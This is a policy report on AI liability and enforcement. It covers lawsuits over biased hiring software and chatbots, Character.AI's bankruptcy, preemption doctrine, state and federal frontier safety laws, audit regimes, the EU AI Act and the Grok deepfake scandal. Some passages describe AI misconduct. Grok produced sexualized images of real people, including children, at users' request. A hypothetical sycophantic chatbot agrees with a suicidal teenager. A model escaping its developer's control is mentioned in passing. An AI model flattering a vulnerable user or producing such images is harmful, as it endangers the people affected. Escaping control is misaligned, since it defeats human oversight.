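Part of Workday's argument about causation is weak. The company points out that applicants reported the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. But people join a suit like this because employers rejected them, so their accounts would look much the same whether or not the software was biased. A useful study would compare how older and younger people fared with the feature on and off, among all applicants, including those who got jobs.

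That comparison is difficult because, as Workday notes, the data it handed over do not include age. Workday has also done its own bias testing, but a judge ruled that attorney-client privilege covers the results, according to Law360. The plaintiffs therefore can't see some evidence that might settle the dispute either way.

If Lin breaks up the group, most of its members would have to sue alone or give up. A claim over one rejected application is seldom worth the cost of hiring a machine learning expert. The case illustrates why liability alone is a poor remedy for biased hiring software, even though the harm is common and the defendant can probably pay.

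Advance rules could make such suits easier to bring. Colorado's SB 26-189, for instance, will require employers to tell rejected applicants about the software's role. The 15,000 people in *Mobley* could have shown much more easily that Workday's software had screened them if every employer had owed them the same notice. But the act doesn't require bias tests, so applicants would still need their own evidence of discrimination.

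State tort and discrimination law can also cover people in other states. In June 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss the California-law claims against Workday because the company has its headquarters in California, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*. Leaving consumer liability to the states therefore gives California considerable influence over harms elsewhere, similar to its influence over frontier safety.

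### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Families who win a case against a chatbot company can still collect very little. Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026. Investors had valued the company at $1 billion in 2023, but it reported assets of $50 million to $100 million, according to Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026). Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that it also had more than $50 million in debt.

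Lawsuits were probably not the main cause of Character.AI's bankruptcy. In its filings, the company blamed high costs first, then "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". As of August it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). But whatever caused the losses, a company that is losing money has nothing set aside for injured users.

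In early December an investment company called Smirks and Pangs won the auction for the chatbot platform. Character.ai valued the bid at over $32 million and said that Disney won a licence to some of the technology, along with certain legal claims, for $20 million (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The cash part of the platform bid was $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The two deals, which still needed court approval, would bring in about $44.7 million in cash, less than the reported debts even before legal fees.

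The buyer in a bankruptcy sale usually takes the business free of most old claims. People with claims against the former owner share what remains after secured lenders and the costs of the case are paid. Suppose $20 million remained for creditors, suppliers were owed $30 million, and ten families had won $10 million each. Claims would total $130 million, so each family would receive about $1.5 million, or 15 cents on the dollar.

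Those figures are invented, and the real families may recover more. Liability insurance might cover some claims, and Google, which joined the January settlements, has far more money than Character Technologies. Bot Mutiny notes that the early bankruptcy filings did not address what would happen to the remaining lawsuits.

Collecting damages from the new owner, Smirks and Pangs, may be no easier. *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an investment fund set it up as an acquisition company in November 2026. If Smirks and Pangs keeps few assets beyond the platform, its owners could run the service with little of their own money at risk from future lawsuits.

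Whether a company can pay therefore depends on the size of the harm relative to the company's size, not on whether the harm is catastrophic. Northgate, the very large laboratory, could pay for any single chatbot death, while Character Technologies might not have been able to pay for ten. This supports compulsory insurance for companion chatbot operators at least as much as for frontier developers. Covering chatbot operators would also be much easier to arrange, because insurers could learn from a growing number of claims and wouldn't have to cover a $100 billion loss.

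### Tort claims under federal safety rules

If Congress sets safety rules for frontier developers, companies will probably argue that the rules displace tort claims as well as state statutes. The Supreme Court rejected that argument for nuclear power but accepted it in a case about cars.

Karen Silkwood worked at a Kerr-McGee plutonium plant in Oklahoma and was contaminated with plutonium in 1974. After she died in a car crash, her father sued the company over the contamination. A jury awarded $505,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages. Kerr-McGee argued that only the federal government could regulate nuclear safety, and that punitive damages under Oklahoma law were a form of safety regulation.

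In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that federal law did not bar the punitive damages. The majority accepted that states could not regulate nuclear safety directly. But it found that Congress had expected people to keep suing under state law, and had chosen to "tolerate whatever tension there was" between federal safety regulation and state lawsuits.

Much of the evidence for that conclusion came from the Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957 to encourage private nuclear power. Large reactor operators must now buy about $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, all operators contribute up to a fixed amount for each reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. The act limits liability to that sum, and Congress must decide whether to compensate victims for anything beyond it. For the most serious accidents,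 operators give up several legal defences, so victims don't have to prove negligence.

Cristian Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes a similar system for frontier AI. Developers would have strict but limited liability for catastrophic incidents and would have to insure against it. Nobody else would be liable, so victims would know whom to sue.

The nuclear system only partly solves the problem of companies that can't pay for the harm they cause. A $16 billion fund would cover less than a sixth of a $100 billion disaster, and the legal limit on liability protects even a company that could pay more. Sharing the cost is also harder in AI because the industry has only a few large developers. Five developers would each owe $3.2 billion to raise the same amount. A shared fund would still give victims far more than they could collect from a small developer, and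 it would give each developer a reason to worry about its competitors' safety.

In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), Alexis Geier was injured in a 1987 Honda Accord that had seat belts but no driver's airbag, and she argued that the missing airbag was a design defect. The federal standard for that model year let manufacturers choose among several kinds of protection and phase them in gradually. A savings clause in the governing statute provided that complying with a federal standard did not exempt a company from common law liability.

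Geier lost 5–4. The majority held that the savings clause did not prevent ordinary conflict preemption, in which a federal rule overrides a state rule that obstructs its purpose. Regulators had wanted a mix of safety devices, and a jury verdict requiring airbags would have undermined that choice.

A frontier developer could make the same argument about the FRONTIER Act. Suppose Northgate's federal safety framework requires extra safeguards only once a model can guide a novice through making a weapon. After an attack by a trained biologist, the victims sue, arguing that the threshold should have been lower. Northgate could reply that Congress deliberately let each developer choose its own threshold, and that a jury may not take that choice away. The act's protection for general laws might not defeat that defence.

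The victims would have a good answer in *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011). The Supreme Court let a family sue over a seat that had only a lap belt, even though the federal rule allowed either a lap belt or a lap-and-shoulder belt, because preserving that choice was not an important federal objective. A court would therefore have to decide why Congress gave developers a choice. If Congress did so because nobody yet knew the right threshold, a jury's finding that one company chose badly would not obstruct a federal objective.

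Congress could avoid years of litigation by stating in a federal safety law that compliance is no defence to a tort claim and that the law does not preempt such claims, even by implication. Under Colorado's act, compliance is already no defence to a discrimination suit. Without similar language, the federal law could leave catastrophe victims with weaker claims than rejected job applicants have when they sue for discrimination.

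### The White House proposal on third-party misuse

The March 2026 White House framework would restrict liability more directly. It recommends that Congress bar states from penalizing AI developers for a "third party's unlawful conduct involving their models". Just Security objects that state law has long held manufacturers responsible for defects that make foreseeable misuse more likely.

The proposal has some justification, because a developer can't foresee everything that millions of users will do, and a general-purpose model that answers chemistry questions will sometimes answer a criminal's. Congress gave gun makers comparable protection in 2005, when it barred most suits over crimes committed with their products.

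Tort law already limits liability for other people's crimes. Victims normally have to show that the developer owed them a duty and that the crime was foreseeable. OpenAI is relying on these limits in a suit alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The company argues that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. If that defence is sound, OpenAI doesn't need a new federal immunity. The immunity would matter most where a developer had reason to expect the crime.

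Its effect would also depend on what "penalize" covers. If the word covers only fines and similar punishments, victims could still recover compensation. If it covers all damages, victims could often recover nothing, because someone who carries out a biological attack or a large fraud rarely has enough money to compensate them. The developer may be the only party that could both prevent the harm and pay for part of it.

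The proposal would affect some harms in each class more than others. It would cover attacks that people plan with a model's help, which are a large part of catastrophic risk. It probably would not cover a model that escapes its developer's control, because no third party would have broken the law. Among consumer harms, it could protect the maker of an image generator that customers use for sexual deepfakes. It would do little for a chatbot company in a case like *Raine*, where the user was the victim.

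Hiring software would be a harder case. If an employer uses a biased tool and breaks state discrimination law, the vendor could try to avoid its share of liability by calling that a third party's unlawful conduct. Mobley's federal claims would survive because the proposal restricts only the states, but the California claims might not.

A narrower rule could protect a developer from state liability for a user's crime only if the developer had taken reasonable precautions against that kind of misuse. Northgate would have a defence if a criminal got past well-tested safeguards, but not if it had released the model after its own tests showed that the safeguards failed. A court could apply the same rule to a biological attack or a sexual deepfake, though reasonable precautions would differ greatly between the two.

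## Who enforces the rules and whether companies comply

A damages suit starts after someone gets hurt. Officials can act earlier, because a company that misses a deadline or skips a promised test may already have broken the law. But they have to find out about the violation first, and some violations are much easier to detect than others.

### How officials learn of a violation

A woman depicted in a fake nude can often prove most of her case. She has the image and knows where it is posted and when she asked the platform to remove it. If the image is still online 48 hours after her request, the platform has probably broken federal law. Officials can rely on complaints to enforce this kind of rule because victims look for the violations themselves.

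When a company breaks a safety promise, there is usually no victim to complain. Suppose Northgate, the very large laboratory, promises to test each model for help with biological weapons before its own staff use it, and then skips the test once. Its published framework looks the same. Some employees know, and an auditor might notice a gap in the records. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that SB 53 gives officials no systematic way to verify compliance, so they have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the California Attorney General's own suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) similarly concludes that SB 53 secures only "disclosure of intent".

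Enforcement of SB 53 therefore depends most on whistleblowers, who are the only people the law allows to sue. An employee who sues over retaliation can recover legal fees if she wins, and the developer bears the burden of proof once she makes an initial showing, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*.

Rejected job applicants, like deepfake victims, have suffered a personal loss, but the evidence is inside a company. In *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection invites people to report employers that used a hiring tool without the audit city law requires. An applicant would first have to know that the employer used such a tool.

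Job applicants occasionally discover that hiring software is biased. Consumer Reports' *New Research* recounts a case in which the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) sued a tutoring company, claiming that its software rejected women over 55 and men over 60. According to the complaint, one applicant reapplied with a later date of birth and got an interview. The company settled for $365,000 in 2023. Most applicants never run such a test, so officials who want to catch biased hiring software have to inspect companies, much as they would for frontier safety.

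### The enforcers and their penalties

State attorneys general do most of the enforcing for both frontier safety and consumer harm rules. For frontier models, other agencies collect the reports. California uses its Office of Emergency Services, and New York uses its Department of Financial Services. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* lists the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security as the administrator in Illinois. None of the three began as a technology regulator, though New York's department has long experience examining companies that are reluctant to disclose their problems. New York's Attorney General has also created an AI unit to enforce the state's frontier act.

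| Law | Who can bring a case | Maximum or typical penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53: frontier safety | Attorney General | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act: frontier safety, from January 2027 | Attorney General | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Federal TAKE IT DOWN Act: removal of intimate images | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | About $53,000 per violation |
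| Texas TRAIGA: harmful intent | Attorney General, after 60 days' notice to fix the problem | $200,000 per violation that the company can't fix |
| California SB 942: marking AI-made media | Attorney General, city attorneys, county counsel | $5,000 per violation per day |
| California SB 243: companion chatbots | Injured users | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
| New York City Local Law 144: hiring tools | City consumer and worker department | $1,500 per violation per day |

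The consumer penalties are smaller per violation but can add up faster. A platform that ignored 1,000 valid removal requests might face $53 million in penalties, while a developer that failed to publish a safety framework might have committed only one violation, with a maximum penalty of $1 million.

The FTC could also act against a frontier developer without a new statute. Its general ban on deceptive practices covers false promises to customers, which might include advertising safety tests and then skipping them. The FTC would need to show that the promise mattered to ordinary customers, which is easier for a promise about a children's chatbot than for an obscure commitment about model weights.

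Consumer harm rules have a longer enforcement record, partly because officials can use older laws. The EEOC used existing discrimination law against the tutoring company, and state attorneys general have already sued OpenAI. The only frontier safety act in force, California's, is eleven months old, and the state's first incident totals aren't due until January 2027.

### New York City's hiring audits

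The best evidence of how companies respond to an AI disclosure rule comes from Local Law 144, which New York City began enforcing in July 2023. Employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor check the tools for bias every year, post a summary of the results and notify candidates.

In the first months of enforcement, researchers from Cornell University, the Data & Society Research Institute and Consumer Reports had 155 students search for the audits at 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. According to Consumer Reports, among the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, the students found 14 audits (about 5 percent) and 12 notices (about 4 percent).

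For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours searching and found 116 audits published by early November 2024, more than a shorter search had found. The audits covered only about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report found that more than 98 percent of these companies use software to track applicants.

Those figures don't prove that most employers broke the law. Some track applicants without scoring them, and some have no jobs in the city. The law covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgment. Under the city's rules, an employer that gives a score the same weight as two other factors can decide that the law doesn't apply, and outsiders can't easily check that decision. Colorado's "materially influence" test has a similar weakness, though the presumption in the state's draft rules would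 help.

Employers may also have had a reason to hide bad results. Most of the audits the students found met the four-fifths rule, an EEOC rule of thumb that each group's selection rate should be at least 80 percent of the highest group's. The researchers suspected that companies with worse results did not publish their audits, because evidence of bias could attract a lawsuit that would cost far more than a city fine.

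Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data on applicants' sex and race could hide violations of the four-fifths rule in published audits. Suppose Tally's hiring tool shortlists 200 of 400 men and 168 of 400 women. The women's selection rate is 42 percent against 50 percent for men, a ratio of 0.84, so the tool passes. But another 200 applicants didn't state their sex. If the tool shortlisted 60 of the 100 men and 20 of the 100 women in that group, the true ratio is 0.72 and the tool fails. Even then, the employer can publish the failing score and keep using the tool, because the law doesn't set a minimum ratio.

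New York City did little to check whether employers complied with its AI hiring law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarizes a review by the New York State Comptroller, who called the city's enforcement "ineffective". City officials found one problem in 32 companies' posted audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. When the staff called the city's hotline about hiring tools, 75 percent of their calls never reached the right department.

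If all 17 problems were real, the department caught about 6 percent of them. At that rate, a $1,500 daily fine costs an employer about $90 a day on average, and less if the department never looks at that employer. The city has agreed to improve its complaint handling and staff training, so the detection rate may rise. For now, Local Law 144 is evidence that a disclosure duty without inspections achieves little, even when the regulator is local and the harm is familiar. That weakens the argument that consumer rules work better because states and cities are close to the people affected.

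### Safety frameworks under SB 53

Frontier developers are easier to find than New York employers because there are only a few of them, and nearly all the difficulty is in judging what they publish.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter AI safety rules, grades companies on their frameworks. Its December 2025 grades, in the *AI Safety Index* (2025), give a baseline from just before SB 53 took effect. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+, Meta and xAI received a D+, and two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, failed.

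The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that all five American companies had published fuller frameworks by July 2026, and attributes this to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union. It still found that the frameworks had "weak teeth", because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions. xAI's framework was also fuller than before, but Bullock still considered it too general to be informative that same month. The two judgments are compatible, since a short document can be fuller than the one it replaced.

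Officials can't directly compare companies' frameworks, because the companies measure different things. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies differ in how they define risk levels, how often they test and what they promise to do about a dangerous model. Some commit to deleting the model's weights, while others would only pause development.

Compliance is also weak evidence that a law is working if the law requires only what companies already do. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the stricter state proposals failed, while modest ones that match industry practice became law. A better test is whether developers keep their promises when doing so becomes inconvenient.

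*Silent Revision* (Zhu 2026) comes closest to measuring that. It traces 710 commitments through twelve revisions of companies' safety frameworks and compares each change with the company's own explanation. A change counts as material if, for example, a company that said it "must" run a test now says it "may". For 64 percent of the material changes, the explanation omitted which commitment had changed, the direction of the change, or both. The explanations did not mention 30 percent of the material changes at all.

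About three quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. Companies made 70 percent of the weakening changes silently, compared with 52 percent of the strengthening ones. xAI published no explanation for any of its four revisions.

These numbers warrant caution because an AI system from Anthropic's Claude family did the first round of coding, including of Anthropic's own frameworks, and no human other than the author checked it independently. Weakening a commitment can also be sensible, for instance when a company drops a test that turned out to measure nothing useful. And many revisions came before SB 53 took effect, when California law didn't require companies to explain them.

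SB 53 now imposes that duty on large developers, but a company can explain its new approach without listing every promise it changed. Zhu recommends requiring a list of the changes. Anthropic already provides this for its main safety policy by publishing marked-up versions. But it has withdrawn the first three of the four versions it describes of its Frontier Compliance Framework, so nobody can check the description against the old text.

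New York's hiring audits have the same problem. Gerchick and colleagues found that employers and auditors replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address, so the old ones disappeared. Zhu counted nine safety framework files whose text companies had changed while keeping the same address or version name. A state-run public archive would fix this for both classes of rules at little cost and could use the same software.

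### Audits and verification under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill from July 2026, would give officials much more information. The U.S. House version would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks. Those requirements would address frameworks as bare as xAI's.

Large developers would need a yearly audit of whether they follow their own frameworks. The largest would also have to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a licensed body that judges whether their safeguards are adequate. Suppose Northgate is in this top tier. The process would then work as follows:

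1. At least every six months, the IVO sends a report to Northgate and the Under Secretary, listing any weaknesses and recommending corrections.
2. Within 14 days, Northgate tells the IVO what it has done or plans to do.
3. Within another seven days, the IVO gives a signed opinion on whether this is enough.
4. Within 30 days of the original report, Northgate sends that opinion to the Under Secretary and publishes a redacted report.

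If the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must alert the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time, for instance after a critical safety incident.

Northgate chooses its own IVO, so it might look for an undemanding one. The bill's main protection against this is the licence. An IVO must show that it is independent of the AI industry. It would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. The threat of lawsuits would do little to keep an IVO honest, because victims of a catastrophe could sue it only for wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence.

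IVOs apply a permissive standard. Safeguards are adequate if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of each. A model with expected benefits of $50 billion and a 1 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster could pass, because the expected harm is $10 billion. An IVO would also have very little evidence for estimating the probability of disaster.

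Under the June draft, a developer could hire an auditor, hand over its records and then do nothing meaningful about the auditor's recommendations, a gap Bullock criticized. The July bill narrows the gap by making the developer respond in writing and publish the result. The developer can be punished for failing to retain an IVO, give it access, respond or publish, but the bill doesn't clearly make it a violation to respond that the company disagrees. The Under Secretary could make some corrections mandatory by rule, although Congress would leave less room for litigation if it put that power in the statute.

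State attorneys general could opt in to receive developers' confidential reports and to sue for the same federal penalties, up to $1 million per violation per day. This would let California's prosecutors keep working on frontier safety even if the bill displaced SB 53. However, a suit by the U.S. Attorney General would prevent states from suing the same company over the same violations, and would pause any state suit already under way. A lenient federal settlement might then end a stronger state case.

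The bill's strongest power is an emergency order, which the Commerce Secretary could use to suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, with renewal only after a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Breaking an order could cost $10 million per violation per day, and a wilful breach would be a crime.

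These procedures would have given Anthropic far more protection than it had in June 2026, when the administration used export controls against Fable 5. The bill makes emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials might still try to use export controls by giving a different reason. The Secretary could also decline to issue an emergency order, and the bill doesn't let the IVO or the Under Secretary issue one instead.

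Trahan's November revision would also let states enforce their own laws. With the federal rules as a floor, California's Attorney General could sue under SB 53 while the U.S. Attorney General pursued a federal case, and a weak federal settlement would not by itself end the state case. However, one missed report could lead to several penalties.

### What the penalties cost a developer

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, or about $185 million a day (Fortune, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...*, 2026). A $1 million penalty under SB 53 would equal about eight minutes of revenue. Under the FRONTIER Act, one violation that continued for 90 days could cost $90 million, or about half a day's revenue. Defying an emergency order for 90 days could cost $900 million, or nearly five days' revenue.

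A company deciding whether to break a rule would compare the penalty with what it would gain, rather than with its revenue. Say Northgate has promised to delay a model until a safeguard works, and releasing it early would bring an extra $50 million in profit. SB 53's maximum penalty would not deter it even if detection were certain. A $90 million federal penalty would deter it only if Northgate thought the chance of paying was above 56 percent. The audits raise that chance, so they may matter more than the size of the fine.

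A company that violated the FRONTIER Act could face a court order to comply as well as a fine, and customers, investors and plaintiffs' lawyers would read about the violation. That may be enough to make a laboratory comply if its business depends on its reputation for safety, but it would be less effective against a company without such a reputation.

A fixed maximum also works badly for small companies. The federal penalties would apply to every frontier developer, including Kestrel, the start-up with $40 million in annual revenue. If Kestrel failed to publish a release report for 90 days, it could face a penalty of more than twice its yearly revenue. A judge could set a lower penalty, but a maximum based on revenue would suit both companies better.

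### Twin peaks

Some countries divide financial regulation between two agencies, a model known as "twin peaks". One checks that banks and insurers are financially sound, and the other checks that financial companies treat customers fairly. Australia adopted the model in 1998 and Britain in 2013. The model resembles a proposal to have one agency for frontier AI safety and another for consumer harm.

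Before 2013, a single British agency, the Financial Services Authority, oversaw both how financial companies treated customers and whether banks were at risk of failing. Britain split these jobs in response to criticism that, before the 2008 financial crisis, the agency had paid too much attention to the first and too little to the second. Customer complaints arrive every day, while a bank can look healthy until shortly before it collapses. An attorney general's office could make the same mistake with AI. If it received 10,000 complaints about chatbots and deepfakes each month and four risk summaries from frontier developers each quarter, its staff would probably deal with the complaints first.

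That is a good argument for giving frontier safety its own staff and budget. Doing so doesn't require a separate agency, since an attorney general could set up a protected unit. New York has put its frontier office in a department that both supervises the soundness of banks and insurers and protects their customers.

Twin peaks also creates a problem when the two goals conflict. A consumer regulator might tell Northgate to delete users' conversations quickly to protect their privacy, while a safety regulator might want the company to keep them so investigators could trace an attack. In finance, British law handles such conflicts by requiring the two agencies to coordinate and letting the one responsible for soundness block certain actions by the other that would threaten financial stability. American proposals for AI would need a similar rule to settle which regulator prevails.

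The comparison fails in two ways. Bank supervisors can measure capital and compare it with a required minimum, but nobody has an equivalent number for catastrophic AI risk. Both British agencies are also national, so their example supports having different enforcers for the two jobs but gives no reason to make one a federal agency and the other a state agency.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union puts both kinds of rules in one law, the AI Act of 2024, but divides the enforcement. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise most other AI systems, including hiring tools. The strictest duties for models apply to those with "systemic risk", which the act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

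Whether the AI Office or a national authority supervises a product depends partly on who built it. If one company makes both a general-purpose model and the system that runs on it, the AI Office can supervise both. The AI Office would therefore supervise Northgate's own chatbot, while a national authority would supervise Tally's hiring tool, which runs on Northgate's model. If that authority couldn't get information it needed about the model, it could ask the AI Office for help. Colorado's Attorney General has no federal office to ask in the same situation.

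Having one office in Brussels enforce both sets of rules avoids some of the trouble with two regulators overseeing one chatbot. But the office would be far from a family worried about a child's conversations, and it also has to watch for biological weapons risks.

The European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is greater. If Anthropic's revenue were $17 billion in every quarter of a year, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion, more than 20 times the 90-day federal penalty. The Commission gained this power only in August 2026, so it is too early to tell how it will use it.

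The American bills are stricter about outside checks. The June draft would require assessment by an independent third party, while the European system relies on a manufacturer's own declaration that its product complies, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center. Europe has separate rules for general-purpose models. Companies that sign the accompanying code of practice must send the AI Office each update to their safety framework, according to Zhu, but they too can describe a revision without listing every changed commitment.

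The European arrangement is also a poor precedent for leaving consumer rules to American states, because national authorities in France and Germany enforce the same statute, while Colorado and Texas write different ones. A closer American equivalent would be a single set of federal consumer rules enforced by state attorneys general, much as the FRONTIER Act would let them enforce frontier safety rules.

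## Harms that fall in both classes

The EU's AI Office can supervise both a company's model and the chatbot the company runs on it. Most American proposals would put frontier safety and consumer harm under different rules or different officials. A serious objection to this split is that one design choice at one company can cause both kinds of harm. How much the objection matters depends on which rules apply to a given harm, who could have prevented it most cheaply, and whether a rule on the product can work without changing the model.

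### Grok's sexual images of real people

In December 2025, xAI let all users generate and edit images with Grok, its chatbot, which is built into the social media platform X. A user could type a short request to have Grok undress the person in an ordinary photograph. xAI and X belonged to the same corporate group, so one business trained the model, wrote its instructions and ran the site where the images spread.

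The images spread quickly. The research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts mentioning Grok in the week after Christmas, according to Computer Weekly. It found people in "minimal attire" in 53 percent of the images, and 81 percent of those people appeared to be women. Not all such images are illegal, but *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more.

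Virginia's Attorney General, Jay Jones, argues that xAI chose this outcome. According to OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026), his lawsuit quotes Grok's published instructions, which told it to "assume good intent" and stated that words such as "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean a person was underage. xAI also marketed a "spicy mode" for explicit content. Vergnolle cites reports that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when the chatbot had tens of millions of monthly users.

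Within weeks, Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans. The British communications regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into X on January 12, and the European Commission followed on January 26. On January 16, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, ordered xAI to stop creating and distributing the images and to report its corrective steps within five days. In a joint letter, 35 attorneys general from states, territories and the District of Columbia called some of Grok's behaviour "a feature, not a bug", according to Kelley Drye's *35 State AGs Don’t Grok xAI, Issue Letter of Concern*. Virginia and Oregon sued on November 23.

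The company, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence, blames "bad actors" among its users. In a statement quoted in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026), it says it tightened its protections promptly and reports offenders to the police.

All the American cases rest on consumer or criminal law. California's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026) cites the state's civil law on sexual deepfakes, its criminal laws on child abuse images and its general law on unfair business practices. Virginia and Oregon are using consumer protection statutes that aren't specific to AI, and Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation.

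SB 53 did not cover the sexual images Grok made of real people, and more victims would not have changed that. Grok was doing what its users asked, not helping to build weapons, acting without supervision or escaping control. The frontier framework that xAI (2026) put into effect on June 30, months after the scandal, does not list such images among its four main kinds of risk, which are weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

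xAI could have prevented the harm far more cheaply than anyone else. It could have rewritten Grok's instructions, filtered the output or left out the editing tool, and any of these steps would have applied to every user at once. Removal after publication requires a separate request for each image, from a victim who first has to find it.

Most of these steps do not change the model, and xAI showed that they were possible. CalMatters (2026) reports that the company blocked Grok from generating images of people in bikinis where such images are illegal. The D.C. Attorney General's *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit* says the attorneys general want another such step, which would let every X user control whether Grok may edit their content.

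A rule on the product, however, has to cover every way of reaching the model. xAI stopped non-paying users from generating images, but Virginia's lawsuit says this only "made that generation profitable". Virginia also alleges that people could still make the images through Grok's separate app and website. Another lawsuit, cited by Vergnolle, alleges that xAI trained Grok on child abuse images. If that is true, no filter would remedy it, because the wrong was committed in training.

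### Gaps between European laws

British and European law both had rules for this kind of harm, but those rules only partly covered Grok. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that it could investigate X because Britain's Online Safety Act covers services where users share content with each other. It could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service, even though the same model could produce the same image there. Britain's data protection regulator did not face this limit, and its inquiry covers both how the company developed Grok and how it deployed it.

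The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services every year. Vergnolle found that none of X's three reports assessed Grok, although the chatbot was part of X or closely connected to it. One report classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". A company that chooses which products its safety report covers can leave out the dangerous one. An American developer could exploit the same weakness by filing separate reports on its model and its platform, neither of which covered the connection between them.

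The EU has since amended the AI Act to ban AI "nudification", and the ban took effect in early December 2026. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2026), it can cover a system if using it without significant technical changes foreseeably and reproducibly produces such images, or if the system lacks adequate safeguards. The ban applies to a deployer that uses the system to make such images. American legislators could also set different tests for makers and deployers without first deciding whether the harm belongs to frontier or consumer law. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed a new ban when it had not yet enforced its existing rules against X.

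### A chatbot that encourages self-harm

Responsibility is harder to assign when a chatbot harms someone through conversation, as plaintiffs allege in the lawsuits against OpenAI and Character Technologies. Suppose a 15-year-old spends weeks telling Northgate's general-purpose chatbot that his family would be better off without him, and the chatbot begins to agree.

Northgate could have intervened at three levels. At the model level, it may have trained the model on ratings from users who preferred agreeable answers, which can teach a model to flatter people and endorse what they say, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. At the system level, the written instructions may tell the chatbot to be a loyal friend, and there may be no filter to check its replies. At the deployment level, the product may let a child talk all night without an age check, a break or a referral to a crisis line.

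Consumer harm laws such as California's SB 243 mainly regulate the second and third levels. SB 53 might conceivably apply too, because a loss of control that causes even one death is a critical safety incident, and the statute's list of definitions, as CounselStack reproduces it, doesn't define "loss of control". But a chatbot that gives terrible advice while obeying its developer's commands is probably not out of control in the intended sense.

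The two classes overlap more in engineering than in law. xAI's frontier framework lists training against sycophancy as a precaution against loss of control, since a model that tells people what they want to hear is harder to supervise. The same training might protect a suicidal teenager, but it might not if xAI tested only whether the model corrects a false statement, because that test doesn't cover a conversation that turns dangerous over several weeks.

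Who could prevent the harm most cheaply depends on who runs the chatbot. If Northgate runs it, Northgate controls all three levels. If 500 small companies rent the model instead and each spends $20,000 on a filter for dangerous replies, the total is $10 million. Northgate might achieve more by retraining the model once for $3 million. But Northgate may not know that a particular user is 15. The company that holds his account is better placed to check his age, limit his sessions and alert a parent.

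A deployment rule can therefore work without changing the model, but it works much better with a well-trained one. Suppose training prevents 95 percent of dangerous replies, and a filter catches 80 percent of the rest. One of every 100 dangerous replies would then reach the user, compared with 20 if there were only the filter. This estimate is too optimistic about the combination, because a filter is likely to miss some of the same subtle conversations that the training missed.

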